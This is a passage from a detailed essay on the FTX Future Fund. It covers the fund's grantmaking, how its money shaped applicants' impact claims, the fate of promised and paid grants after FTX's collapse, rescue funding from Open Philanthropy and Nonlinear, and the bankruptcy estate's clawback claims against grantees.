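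Another entrant gave numbers but left out the one the case depended on, the fraction of readers who would become contributors to effective altruism. The plan was to offer about 10,000 libraries free books on effective altruism and related subjects, from a menu of about 30 titles, at roughly $20 a book. The entrant assumed that finding one new contributor is worth $200,000 and that each book has one reader a year, and concluded that the benefits would far exceed the cost. On these assumptions, a book pays for itself in its first year if one reader in 10,000 becomes a contributor, or over ten years if one in 100,000 does. A commenter suggested first asking libraries how often people borrow *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's book about effective altruism.

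People in the thread also competed to be ambitious. One person proposed small offices for effective altruists in cities such as Boston and New York. Someone replied with "a more ambitious version", a standard office in up to 100 towns and cities. A third proposal, "even more ambitious", was to found a city with its own school and restaurant. Neither larger proposal included a goal that the first office had to meet before anyone built the next.

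The most popular public entries were a poor guide to what the fund wanted. One reader compared the awards with the votes and found that the three winners who had posted publicly averaged 20 points, and none was among the 75 highest-rated comments. The nine public entries that received honourable mentions averaged 39, and the 21 highest-rated public entries averaged 52. Half the winners had entered privately, so the votes covered only part of the field.

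### What rejected applicants could learn

Entrants in the competition could see what had won, but in the open call the fund gave no reasons for the vast majority of its rejections, and few applicants described their proposals in public. One who was "gutted" by a rejection commented under the launch post that they had proposed a way to help organisations improve their social impact and communicate about it. That description could fit many projects, although the application itself may have been more specific.

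The policy came up again in the comments on *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, which Beckstead posted in May 2022. A commenter called Tee reported that the fund had rejected some established organisations or given them less money than they had asked for, and that their backers then asked what this meant about the quality of the project or its leader. The leaders could not tell them. Beckstead replied that giving feedback on so many applications would take a great deal of time. He also worried that angry applicants might use a badly worded reply on Twitter or in a lawsuit, which he thought was unlikely for any one rejection but a substantial risk over thousands.

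Another commenter had interviewed job candidates for TripleByte, a company that gave all of them feedback. Interviewers ticked boxes, and the company's system assembled an email from prewritten paragraphs. This took about 30 seconds per candidate, and the feared lawsuits had not happened. At that rate, the fund could have answered all of its roughly 1,630 rejected applicants in about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. A commenter on the other side said he would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it, which is sensible, but 14 hours of work would not have halved anyone's chances.

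The TripleByte interviewer added that rejected people make up their own theories about why, and that most of the theories he had heard from effective altruists were very cynical. Applicants who do not know whether the reviewers disliked the plan, the person or the description are likely to rewrite the description for their next application, because it is the easiest of the three to change.

### The planned question about survival

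Beckstead's replies in the same discussion were the best public guide to what would have helped an applicant. The team estimated cost-effectiveness in only a minority of cases, usually when its members disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. For many other applications, he kept in mind standard estimates of the size of each threat to human survival, similar to Toby Ord's, and of how much people could do about it. The most important considerations were usually whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how quickly the budget could sensibly grow.

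So the fund already had its own view of the last steps in a theory of impact and needed applicants to supply the first ones. But in June it considered asking them for both. A new form would have invited applicants to write more concretely about what they would do, and about how that work would raise the odds that humanity survives or flourishes thousands of years from now.

Asking what people would do directly addressed vagueness, but the question about survival is harder to defend. Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A grant of $250,000, about the average for the fund's AI grants, is one four-thousandth of that sum, so it would lower the risk by 1 in 400,000. An applicant could write this on the form, but the number would come entirely from the assumption about the billion dollars, so it would be the same for a good summer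 course as for a bad one.

A commenter who had made structured estimates for another grantmaker described related difficulties. One key input was the applicants' competence, which they could hardly judge themselves. The final scores also varied enormously, and a few were so high that nearly everyone else looked bad by comparison. Applicants who knew this would have had a strong reason to claim they belonged among those few.

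The question might still have been useful as a filter. Many applicants had projects with little connection to the fund's goals, and some of them might have given up when they realized they had no honest answer. Others would have found a connection, as the founder of the children's book project did, and the fund would have had more strained arguments to read. The fund never held another open call, so nobody found out which effect was larger.

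### The argument over abundant money

Meanwhile, people in effective altruism (EA) were arguing about what so much money was doing to them. In April 2022, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) raised two worries, though Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably justified. The first was that paid flights, restaurant dinners and student retreats could make the movement look wasteful and self-serving, and so put off the people it most wanted to attract. The second was that the money could affect how members formed their beliefs.

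Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free book on effective altruism and then learns that anyone who starts a longtermist university group can get pay, travel and almost any resources they need. Such a student would have little reason to examine the case for longtermism closely. He had spoken to organisers who were not convinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway, and had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip. He thought applicants could make the claims about impact that a funder wants without lying, because people easily come to believe what benefits them financially. He added that recipients may find it harder to criticise their funders, which would make the problem harder to notice.

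Beckstead replied in May that the FTX Foundation had done little funding of this kind, all of it very recent, and was not the main funder of most of what the critics were discussing. That is a good reason not to blame the Future Fund for the dinners and retreats of early 2022. His argument was weaker by mid-June, when the fund had made 61 grants for effective altruism.

In his May essay, MacAskill agreed that people might be "incentivised to believe whatever will help them get funding", but he guessed that too much deference to people with a reputation for being clever was a bigger danger. He offered the regranting programme as a partial remedy, because someone with an unusual idea could now take it to many people with different views. He worried more that effective altruists would do too little with the money than that they would spend it badly. MacAskill was on the fund's team, so he was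 partly defending his own programme. The remedy was also incomplete, since the fund chose the regrantors, kept their names private and paid them partly according to whether its staff later backed the same projects.

Habryka's reply to MacAskill is the most direct evidence that the money changed how people thought. He expected that within five years some people would work full-time on proposals designed to please particular funders. He also feared that he had already started asking which plans could "meaningfully absorb all this money" instead of which had the best chance of success, and that this had made him worse at solving the problem. This is only one person's account of himself, but it describes the same confusion between spending and succeeding that the fund saw in its applications. Habryka was an experienced member of the community, so newcomers misreading the form cannot be the whole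 explanation.

Another commenter saw nothing wrong with people studying what a funder wants. Global health charities work hard to be recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and in doing so they collect better evidence and change their programmes. Tailoring does good in this case because GiveWell can check whether a charity's pills reach children, so the surest way to impress it is to deliver them. A longtermist funder cannot check whether a grant has made extinction less likely, and, as the same commenter acknowledged, it may have to rely more on whether applicants share its values. Applicants can imitate those values more easily than they can fake the delivery of pills.

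Some people feared outright fraud. *The vultures are circling* passed on hearsay about Discord chat groups where people discussed how to game grant applications. Its main example was the $50,000 scholarship offered by the Atlas Fellowship, which had $5 million from the Future Fund. A comment on *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics*, which named grift as the biggest risk, argued that dishonest applicants do more damage than the money they waste, because they benefit when nobody can tell who is doing real work and so have a reason to make the whole field more confusing.

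Big claims are poor evidence of dishonesty, though. After Klee listed some projects as grifts on his blog, a reader defended two of the applicants, who had replied at length to traders' objections on the prediction market site Manifold. The reader thought the projects looked like their life's work. If so, reviewers who treat inflated impact stories as a sign of fraud will often catch enthusiasts instead, while a careful fraud can get past them by writing modestly.

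### How much of this the fund caused

Other funders also put pressure on applicants. *Grant applications and grand narratives* (Elizabeth, 2023) quoted questions from three of them. The grant programme Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund both asked what impact a project would have on the world and what its "path to impact" was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for a plan to improve humanity's "long term prospects for survival and flourishing", which is close to the question the Future Fund had considered.

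Elizabeth typically applied for money for narrow projects, such as nutrition tests to see whether vegan effective altruists had deficiencies. In *Grant applications and grand narratives* she described feeling an urge "to make things up" when she reached the impact question, and to claim effects far larger and more certain than she believed. Then she wanted to give up, because lying was wrong and the impact she believed in looked too small. She conceded that the pressure has some benefits, since funders are looking for a few enormous successes.

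She wrote in July 2023, eight months after the Future Fund closed, so she could not have been hoping for its money. Her post does not show when the three funders began asking these questions, so they could have followed the Future Fund's example. That seems unlikely for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was older and had the same aim in its name. Funders who care about the far future probably all create this pressure.

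The emphasis on scale is easier to trace to the Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, so applicants had little reason to ask it for $100 million. The Future Fund said it wanted projects that could spend such sums, asked applicants for the figure, and received requests of that size. Part of this effect would have occurred without any mention of scale, because the Future Fund was new and had up to $1 billion to spend.

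The evidence that the fund changed what people worked on is weaker. Nearly all of it comes from the fund's own June update, and the team had no earlier round of applications to compare with. The ideas list substantially shaped only about four of the funded projects. Many of the applicants who interested the fund were already working in its areas and would probably have given another funder a similar account of their impact.

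A better test would compare what the same people wrote to the Future Fund and to the Long-Term Future Fund in the same months. If they proposed grander projects only to the Future Fund, its money or its questions would be the likely cause. But the Future Fund had promised to keep applications private, and the people it influenced most may well be among the 1,630 or so it turned down.

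## Grants promised but never paid

### The resignation and the bankruptcy filing

In early November 2022, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held too much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTX soon ran short of cash, and Bankman-Fried's fortune fell by nearly 94%, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

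The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their public statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some reports, including *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), date both events to 11 November. But Reynolds's article, published at 8:07 on Friday morning, New York time, dated the resignation to Thursday. A statement posted on Thursday evening in America would have been dated Friday in London, where Howcroft was writing.

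The team gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. They no longer worked for the fund, so they had no authority over any money it had left.

### Why a commitment gave so little protection

A foundation with an endowment owns its own investments, so it can keep paying grants after its founder goes broke. The Future Fund never disclosed an endowment, and its plans depended on a fortune held mostly as stakes in FTX and Alameda. Open Philanthropy also depended on a few rich people, but it pointed out in November 2022 that some of its main donors' money was already in foundations.

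A grantee could in principle have sued, but American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gave something in return or reasonably relied on the promise, for example by resigning from a job. Even a grantee who won would have had only a claim against the body that made the promise. If that body was part of the bankruptcy, the grantee would have been one of many creditors, including FTX's customers, whose repayment the company's new chief executive called his top priority. If it was outside the bankruptcy, it was a charity that might have had no money left. FTX's representatives would not tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was in the proceedings. For someone owed $20,000 or $30,000, the legal fees could easily have exceeded the grant.

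The harm to grantees depended largely on when the fund paid them. Those who had received their whole grant had the money, though the FTX estate might later ask for it back. Some who were still waiting for a first payment had already moved or started work. Those receiving instalments could miss the remaining payments and also be asked to return the earlier ones.

Suppose an organisation was promised $400,000 over two years in two equal payments, received the first, and hired two people expecting the full amount. Six months later it has spent $100,000 and has $100,000 left. It expected to employ them for another 18 months, but the money will last only six. If it sets the $100,000 aside in case the estate claims it, it has to stop paying them immediately.

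The non-profit newsroom ProPublica was also waiting for money from another of Bankman-Fried's charities, Building a Stronger Future. It had received the first part of a $5 million grant in February 2022 and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024. Kahn reported that the charity put those payments on hold after the collapse. ProPublica told its staff it would continue the work with other resources, which a graduate student living on a grant could not do.

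Losses could also reach people who had no grant from the fund. Some grantees had planned to pass money on to others, who also lost out. Groups that used a grantee's services could lose them. In a comment on *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, a post about a technical support service for effective altruist groups, one user wrote that Markus, who provided the support, had quickly solved problems that would have taken the user hours.

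### The Cambridge student

The clearest public account of an unpaid grant concerns Korbinian Kettnaker, whom the fund had awarded $158,000 for a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. His fees were about £27,000 a year and his stipend £18,000. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, the grant would have covered a little under three of the four years he expected the degree to take.

He started in October 2022, before any money had arrived, because he thought it would come in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX, he did not at first connect the news with his own funding. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

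He told Howcroft this in an interview, and neither the university nor the fund's former staff gave their side, but nothing in the account is implausible. After the collapse, he had less than three months to replace a grant for several years' study, and that time included Christmas and most of Open Philanthropy's pause on new commitments. Howcroft does not report whether the grantee applied to Open Philanthropy. Philosophy of computer science might have counted as work on AI risk, depending on his topic.

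In Howcroft's report, Reuters counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects. Those figures come from the fund's announcements, so they show how much universities were due to receive, not how much they lost. Another student believed, based on online groups, that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. This guess is hard to reconcile with the fund's count of 262 grants of all kinds by June, unless the fund or the organisations it supported made many more small grants afterwards.

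### AI safety grantees

Detailed first-hand accounts of unpaid AI safety grants are harder to find. Grantees had good reason to keep quiet, since the estate's lawyers might take an interest in anything they wrote about their finances. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, people connected with the AI groups would speak only anonymously about their fear of having to return money.

The best-documented case is a grantee that the fund had already paid. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it would set aside its $1.25 million and return it to FTX's customers or creditors when it could do so responsibly. ARC had spent little of the money and could afford to return it because other supporters were willing to fill the gap. Newcomers with a first grant usually had no other funders.

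Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, had a $250,000 grant from the Future Fund. Minh, one of its interns, wrote that it had lost this money in the collapse. Others in the discussion assumed that the fund had already paid the grant, and Nonlinear's replies about what it would and would not do with Future Fund money suggest that it had some. It is unclear from the discussion whether Nonlinear had the money but did not feel free to spend it, or whether Minh meant an unpaid part of the grant.

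Entrants to the Worldview Prize had worked without any commitment of payment. In *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced*, one entrant described spending a couple of weeks working through the arguments about AI risk from first principles, with five more weeks of research and writing planned. A prize offers less protection than a grant because entrants have no claim to money until the judges choose a winner. Open Philanthropy answered this entrant's question about replacement funding when it announced its 2023 contest.

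### Open Philanthropy's pause

Grantees who had lost their funding could most obviously turn to Open Philanthropy, which had no money in FTX. Within days, Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its grants for longtermist work, announced a pause on most new commitments on AI, biological risk and the growth of effective altruism. He expected the pause to last about a month. Open Philanthropy would still make some urgent grants in that time, especially small ones that seemed very likely to be good enough to fund. It would also keep its existing commitments and prevent harmful disruption to the work of its main grantees.

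He said the pause was needed to decide how far to raise the "bar", meaning how good a project must be for Open Philanthropy to fund it. Suppose a funder can afford 100 grants and receives 150 good applications, so it funds two-thirds of them. If another funder collapses and 100 more applications of the same quality arrive, the first funder can fund only 40%, and it turns away projects it would have supported a month earlier. So the collapse of FTX also hurt applicants who had never dealt with it.

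FTX's collapse was one reason longtermist funding became scarcer. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen, and more people were seeking longtermist funding.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about how much of the Future Fund's portfolio Open Philanthropy should take on. One wanted it to increase its longtermist spending significantly for about a year. Another replied that some projects might never find a new funder, so funding them for a year or more could waste money. That reader proposed grants of about three months to let people wind down weak projects and find other work, and thought the worst fifth of the fund's projects might deserve no more than that.

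A third reader suggested asking the fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. The staff had already evaluated these projects, and the people and ideas were as good as before the collapse, so replacing some of the lost money ought to fund unusually good work. This argument is strong for projects the staff had examined closely, such as the largest staff-led grants, but weaker for the regrants, which they had screened only quickly. For those, Open Philanthropy would have needed the regrantors' opinions too.

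### How Open Philanthropy reset its bar

Karnofsky (2023) announced on 30 January, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, that the pause was over. It had ended about a month earlier, after roughly seven weeks.

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, together with some by FTX-linked funders. Rankers asked which of two grants they would make if they could make only one, relying on rough estimates of impact and on intuition. Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. Open Philanthropy decided to fund projects in the top four tiers, and projects in the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when they would take little time to investigate.

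About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist spending would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70% the top five. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of how much would still have met the new bar. He did not publish a figure for the FTX-linked grants. If the Future Fund's grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's, roughly half of their money would have qualified, though this is only a guess. The fund had deliberately looked for people and projects that other funders had missed, and a different funder might have ranked many of them low.

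The exercise also shows that Open Philanthropy could have rescued more people than it did. Under its guidelines, longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the available capital in about 20 years. Karnofsky held back because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the money for the next few years. That was a sensible reason to save, but a student with a January deadline could not wait, and a project that closes for lack of money may not be there to fund later.

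### The call to stranded grantees

During the pause, Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for people who worked in its longtermist areas and had been hurt by the fund's collapse. The call was open to grantees who had not received some or all of their money, grantees who wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return it, and anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in another way. Grantees with enough money for the next few months could also apply.

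It said it would judge the applications by the same standard as any others and might reject a sizeable fraction of them, though it would count the benefits of stability and continuity in their favour. It planned to answer urgent requests first and most others within six weeks.

An applicant called Vael reported that Open Philanthropy told people to write nothing new and to attach what they had sent to the Future Fund. Its form had one box for fewer than 20 words and another for fewer than 150. This saved time for people who had just lost their income, but Open Philanthropy would start with arguments for impact written for a funder with different priorities. An open-call applicant might have stressed how large a project could grow, while Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. People with regrants may have had little to attach,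 because a regrantor had sometimes found them and made the case for them. The short form was probably still the right choice, because Open Philanthropy could ask for more later.

Among other things, the call funded career transition plans for individual grantees. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 in total for these plans but did not say how many people shared it. If each received about $40,000, similar to the Future Fund's regrants to Thomas Kwa and Andi Peng for a few months of alignment work, the money would have gone to about 19 people.

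The other was Open Philanthropy's grant of $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. A network generalises well if it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. This matters for safety because developers cannot test an AI system in every situation it will face, so their confidence in it depends partly on understanding how it will behave in new ones. Goldstein's grant was for continuing research, whereas the money for individuals was for their next step, which might have been outside the field.

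These total about $1.1 million. The true total was higher because Open Philanthropy listed many organisations that received money through the call on separate pages. Five months later, a commenter asked how many grants the programme had made and how much it had spent, but nobody answered under the post.

A $250,000 Future Fund regrant for the inverse scaling contest's prize money may belong with these. Open Philanthropy later gave FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, $49,500 to support the contest, about a fifth of the original amount. Open Philanthropy did not describe its grant as a replacement, and the contest may have received some of its FTX money before the collapse.

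### Nonlinear's emergency fund and other donors

Some grantees could not wait six weeks. On 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered grantees less than $10,000 each in bridge funding, to cover them until longer-term funding was in place. The form took under ten minutes to fill in. The money came from Nonlinear's budget, its founders and other individual donors, not from FTX.

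Minh, who helped with the programme, wrote that Nonlinear had received about 40 applications and approved about ten of the most urgent. Eight applicants needed an answer in less than a week, one of them in less than three days. Minh wrote that the organisers gave priority to people in immediate financial or personal trouble and to projects that would otherwise have had to stop.

Nonlinear's ten grants of under $10,000 each came to less than $100,000, which was small beside Open Philanthropy's effort, although Nonlinear may have approved more later. The grants were useful because they were fast. A few thousand dollars could pay someone's rent while they waited for Open Philanthropy's decision, but it could not have replaced a grant like Kettnaker's.

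Much of the discussion under the announcement was about second-hand complaints, passed on by an anonymous commenter, about how Nonlinear had treated its staff. Nonlinear's leaders disputed them. True or not, the complaints may have put off some applicants and donors at a time when grantees had few other options.

Some readers of the blogger Scott Alexander, who ran his own small grant programme, wanted to help. In an email that EA Forum user JanB published with his permission, Alexander directed donors with more than $250,000 to Open Philanthropy and everyone else to Nonlinear. He also reported that the Future Fund's former team was advising Open Philanthropy, so one reader's suggestion to consult them had some effect.

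Alexander thought both groups would be unusually willing to help projects that were marginal by their normal standards, because they wanted to protect effective altruism's reputation as a safe place to do charitable work. Open Philanthropy's own call suggested a less generous approach. The call is better evidence of what applicants could expect, because Alexander said he knew only what was in the public posts.

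When Nonlinear stopped taking applications, it sent people to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund also remained open to individuals, but it too was short of money by the following September. Grantees who applied to these funders competed with everyone else whose plans had depended on FTX.

### How much the fund left unpaid

There seems to be no reliable public total for the unpaid grants. The $160 million sometimes given as that total is the amount the fund said it had awarded by 1 September, as Kahn reported. Howcroft said the fund had "spent" $132 million by June, but that figure also counted awards, whether or not the fund had paid them.

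Even if someone published both totals, subtracting payments from awards would not quite show how much grantees lost in the collapse, because the fund's list included at least one grant that the recipient had turned down. The fund's website listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, the statistics website. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had rejected the offer after their own checks and that the organisation had received nothing.

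The unpaid share of the Future Fund's grants was probably larger by value than by number. Most of its grants were small, and a fund is more likely to pay a student $10,000 in one go than to pay an organisation several million dollars that way. Grants awarded in the autumn were probably the least likely to have been paid.

The fund's database listed about $32 million in AI awards by August, so unpaid AI grants could not have come to much more than that unless the fund made large new awards in the autumn. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was the investment in Anthropic, leaving a little over $30 million for the others. Both the $32 million and the $30 million mix paid and unpaid money. A substantial part had been paid, including $1.25 million to ARC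 and $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety.

Open Philanthropy was in the best position to estimate the unpaid total, because its form asked applicants how much the Future Fund had promised them and how much of that had never arrived. It does not appear to have published the sum, which would leave out grantees who did not apply.

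## Grants already paid and the bankruptcy estate's claim on them

Grantees who had already been paid could still have to return the money. When an American company goes bankrupt, its estate can sometimes recover payments the company made beforehand and share the money among creditors, which is called a clawback. This can happen even if the recipient did nothing wrong, so a student who had already spent a grant on rent could in principle owe the whole sum.

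Worried grantees turned to Molly Kovite, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who could not advise them individually because Open Philanthropy was her only client. Within days of the bankruptcy filing, she explained the two main kinds of claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (Kovite, 2022). The estate could try to recover "preferences" from the 90 days before the filing and "fraudulent transfers" from the two years before it. She expected the process to take years, and thought the delay would at least give distressed people time before they made big decisions.

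### Payments in the last 90 days

A preference is a payment made shortly before a bankruptcy that puts one creditor ahead of the others. If a company has $100 left and owes $100 to each of two suppliers, paying one in full leaves nothing for the other. The estate can undo the payment and give each supplier $50.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), the estate has to prove five things:

- The payment benefited a creditor.
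- It was for a debt that the company already owed.
- The company was insolvent at the time.
- The company paid within 90 days before the filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider.
- The creditor got more than it would have received in a liquidation.

Courts presume that the company was insolvent during those 90 days, so a grantee who disagrees has to produce evidence.

For example, the estate later sued over a payment to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that houses Lightcone Infrastructure. According to the estate's complaint, CFAR received this FTX money on 18 August 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports that CFAR received a $2 million grant in March and then 14 more transfers totalling $2.9 million, an average of about $207,000. This example assumes that the August payment was $200,000, close to that average.

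FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, so the 90-day preference period began on 13 August. The payment to CFAR came 85 days before the filing, just inside that period. If FTX had paid a week earlier, the estate could not have claimed the money as a preference unless CFAR was an insider.

It is harder to say whether FTX owed the money. If the fund signed a binding agreement in July to pay $200,000, CFAR was a creditor by August and the payment settled a debt. If the fund had only announced a gift, it owed CFAR nothing and the payment was not a preference. This may be why lawyers told one reader of Kovite's post that preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees, although the reader did not know their reasons. Kovite had written that the estate would "probably" ask for such money back. Another reader pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs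 little and the estate might send one even if it doubted it could win in court.

A creditor can keep a preference if it gave the company something of similar value in exchange at about the same time. Some grantees hoped their charitable work would count. One commenter doubted this, because the work may benefit the world but doesn't benefit FTX's creditors. Another replied that the grants might have improved FTX's reputation, but admitted this argument was cynical. The argument is also weak because the statute requires "money or money's worth".

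Routine payments have some protection too, but the Future Fund was less than six months old on 18 August and had little payment history to show what was routine. The estate also cannot recover a preference if the recipient's payments totaled less than $7,575. That rule would have protected the smallest student regrants from preference claims, but not from other kinds of claims.

### Fraudulent transfers over two years

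Under the U.S. Code, the estate can also undo fraudulent transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, so every grant it paid fell within that period.

The estate can win a fraudulent transfer claim by proving that the payer made the transfer with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, even if the recipient, such as CFAR, took no part in the fraud and did not know about it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, which strengthened the estate's position, but the verdict was not about his grants. A defendant could still argue that he made them to reduce the risk from AI, even if the money was not his to give.

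The estate can also win without proving intent if the payment was a "constructively fraudulent transfer". It must show that the payer received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and that the payer was insolvent, had too little capital left for its business, or expected to take on debts it could not pay. A gift meets the first condition almost by definition. The estate would still have to prove that FTX was in financial trouble on 18 August, because the presumption of insolvency applies only to preferences.

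A binding promise from FTX would help CFAR here, because paying off an existing debt counts as giving value. But it would also expose CFAR to a preference claim, and the estate could challenge the promise itself if FTX got nothing in return. The table shows how the August payment would be treated in each case.

| Claim | FTX had made a binding promise in July | FTX had made no binding promise |
|---|---|---|
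| Preference | Strong, unless the payment was routine | Fails, because FTX owed nothing |
| Constructively fraudulent transfer | The estate first has to undo the promise | Succeeds if FTX was insolvent on 18 August |
| Transfer with intent to defraud | Depends on what FTX's managers intended | Depends on what FTX's managers intended |

The March payment was 253 days before the filing, so for an ordinary creditor only the last two rows would matter.

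A recipient who acted in good faith may keep a fraudulent transfer to the extent that it gave the payer value. That defence gives most charities little protection, since they gave FTX nothing its creditors could use. Since 1998, an exemption has also covered donations to charity of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if the donor has regularly given on that scale. But the donor must be a "natural person", not a company. The exemption also does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors, or to a grant made directly to a student, who is not a charity.

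### Why it mattered who had paid

The Future Fund paid grantees through several bodies, including a charity called FTX Foundation Inc. and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The bankruptcy filing covered 134 entities, apparently the whole corporate group.

If one of those companies had paid a grantee directly, the estate could apply the rules above to that payment. If the foundation had paid, the estate first had to undo the transfer from the company to the foundation, then pursue the grantee as the next recipient of the same money. A commenter on a later post by Kovite thought the first step would be easy because the foundation had given the companies nothing of value and some of its directors had taken part in the fraud.

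A grantee could not assume that money from a charity was safe from the estate. The American Bankruptcy Institute described a case in which a judge held churches liable for almost $1.4 million. He reasoned that the charity exemption is a defence when an estate tries to undo a transfer, but not when it sues under the separate provision for collecting the money. Later recipients may have a separate defence if they gave something of value in good faith to whoever paid them. A researcher who did agreed work for a charity has a better argument for this defence than someone who received a gift.

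Early in the bankruptcy case, FTX's representatives declined to say whether the foundation was one of the bankrupt companies. It evidently was not, because the estate later sued it along with CFAR (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024).

### From voluntary returns to a subpoena

In December 2022, the estate announced a process for returning money voluntarily. It said it would sue those who did not return "avoidable" payments, and would charge interest only from the date of a suit, so waiting for a lawyer's advice would not add interest. In response, Kovite (2022) warned grantees in *Process for returning FTX funds announced* to get a signed release from further claims in exchange for any repayment, because they might otherwise face a second demand for the same money.

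The timing of repayment could also affect taxes. A commenter suggested, without being sure, that an American whose grant counted as self-employment income might owe social security taxes on it for 2022 and get no matching relief after repaying it in a later year. The commenter advised asking a tax lawyer before the end of December.

The aftermath of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud gave FTX grantees some hope of leniency. According to the same discussion, the trustee recovering money for Madoff's victims dropped or decided against 533 suits because of hardship. He settled with the charity Hadassah for about 58% of the amount he could have sought, to avoid forcing a hospital to close. He also did not pursue $84 million that a charitable foundation had already given away, though it is unclear whether his reasons were legal or moral.

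On 25 October 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX's estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain details of payments and any contracts from the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The dates would show which payments fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and a contract might show that FTX owed the money. Some of the money may have been open to both kinds of claim. The request was not a lawsuit, and it is unclear how the matter ended.

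In 2024, a court-appointed independent examiner reported on the wider campaign, and Kovite pointed grantees to a passage about donations. The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had listed over 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies. It pursued the largest first, then the next largest, and then worked with a smaller firm, Landis, to recover smaller ones. Without suing anyone, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, an average of at most $1.4 million each, which is far more than a typical regrant.

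The firm concluded that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing. If a lawsuit costs $30,000 and the estate has a 70% chance of winning, it loses money on average by suing for less than about $43,000. A letter costs much less, so the estate could still ask for money it would never sue over. Kovite knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received such letters, and she did not know the estate's cutoff. She suggested that anyone already working with a bankruptcy lawyer should mention the examiner's finding. The finding gave small grantees a reason to negotiate, but the estate could still pursue them.

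### Effective Ventures repaid everything from 2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects were legally part of Effective Ventures, which consisted of one charity in the United States and another in Britain. In late 2023 the estate asked the court to approve a settlement in which the American charity would pay about $22.5 million, as Habryka noted on the EA Forum. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Together they paid $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

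In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter who had read the settlement thought Effective Ventures had probably decided it had no viable defence for the 2022 money. The 2018 payments were more than four years old, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent so early. The commenter also considered whether Effective Ventures expected to do better in court but feared the damage to its reputation.

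Most of the FTX money given to the American charity was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. The Atlas Fellowship accounted for $2.5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can for about $750,000 each. Effective Ventures said that these projects would not have to contribute and that it would not use other money donated to specific projects. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but Effective Ventures' statement did not say where the money came from.

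According to the settlement papers, suing many of the smaller recipients of regrants from Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical, and those recipients might have had additional defences.

Effective Ventures settled without a lawsuit, so its payment was probably part of the $70 million. If so, it made up about 38% of the total, and the other nonprofits paid at most about $860,000 each on average. Outside effective altruism, Stanford University, which employed Bankman-Fried's father, also agreed to return its FTX gifts in full, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

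### The lawsuit against Lightcone

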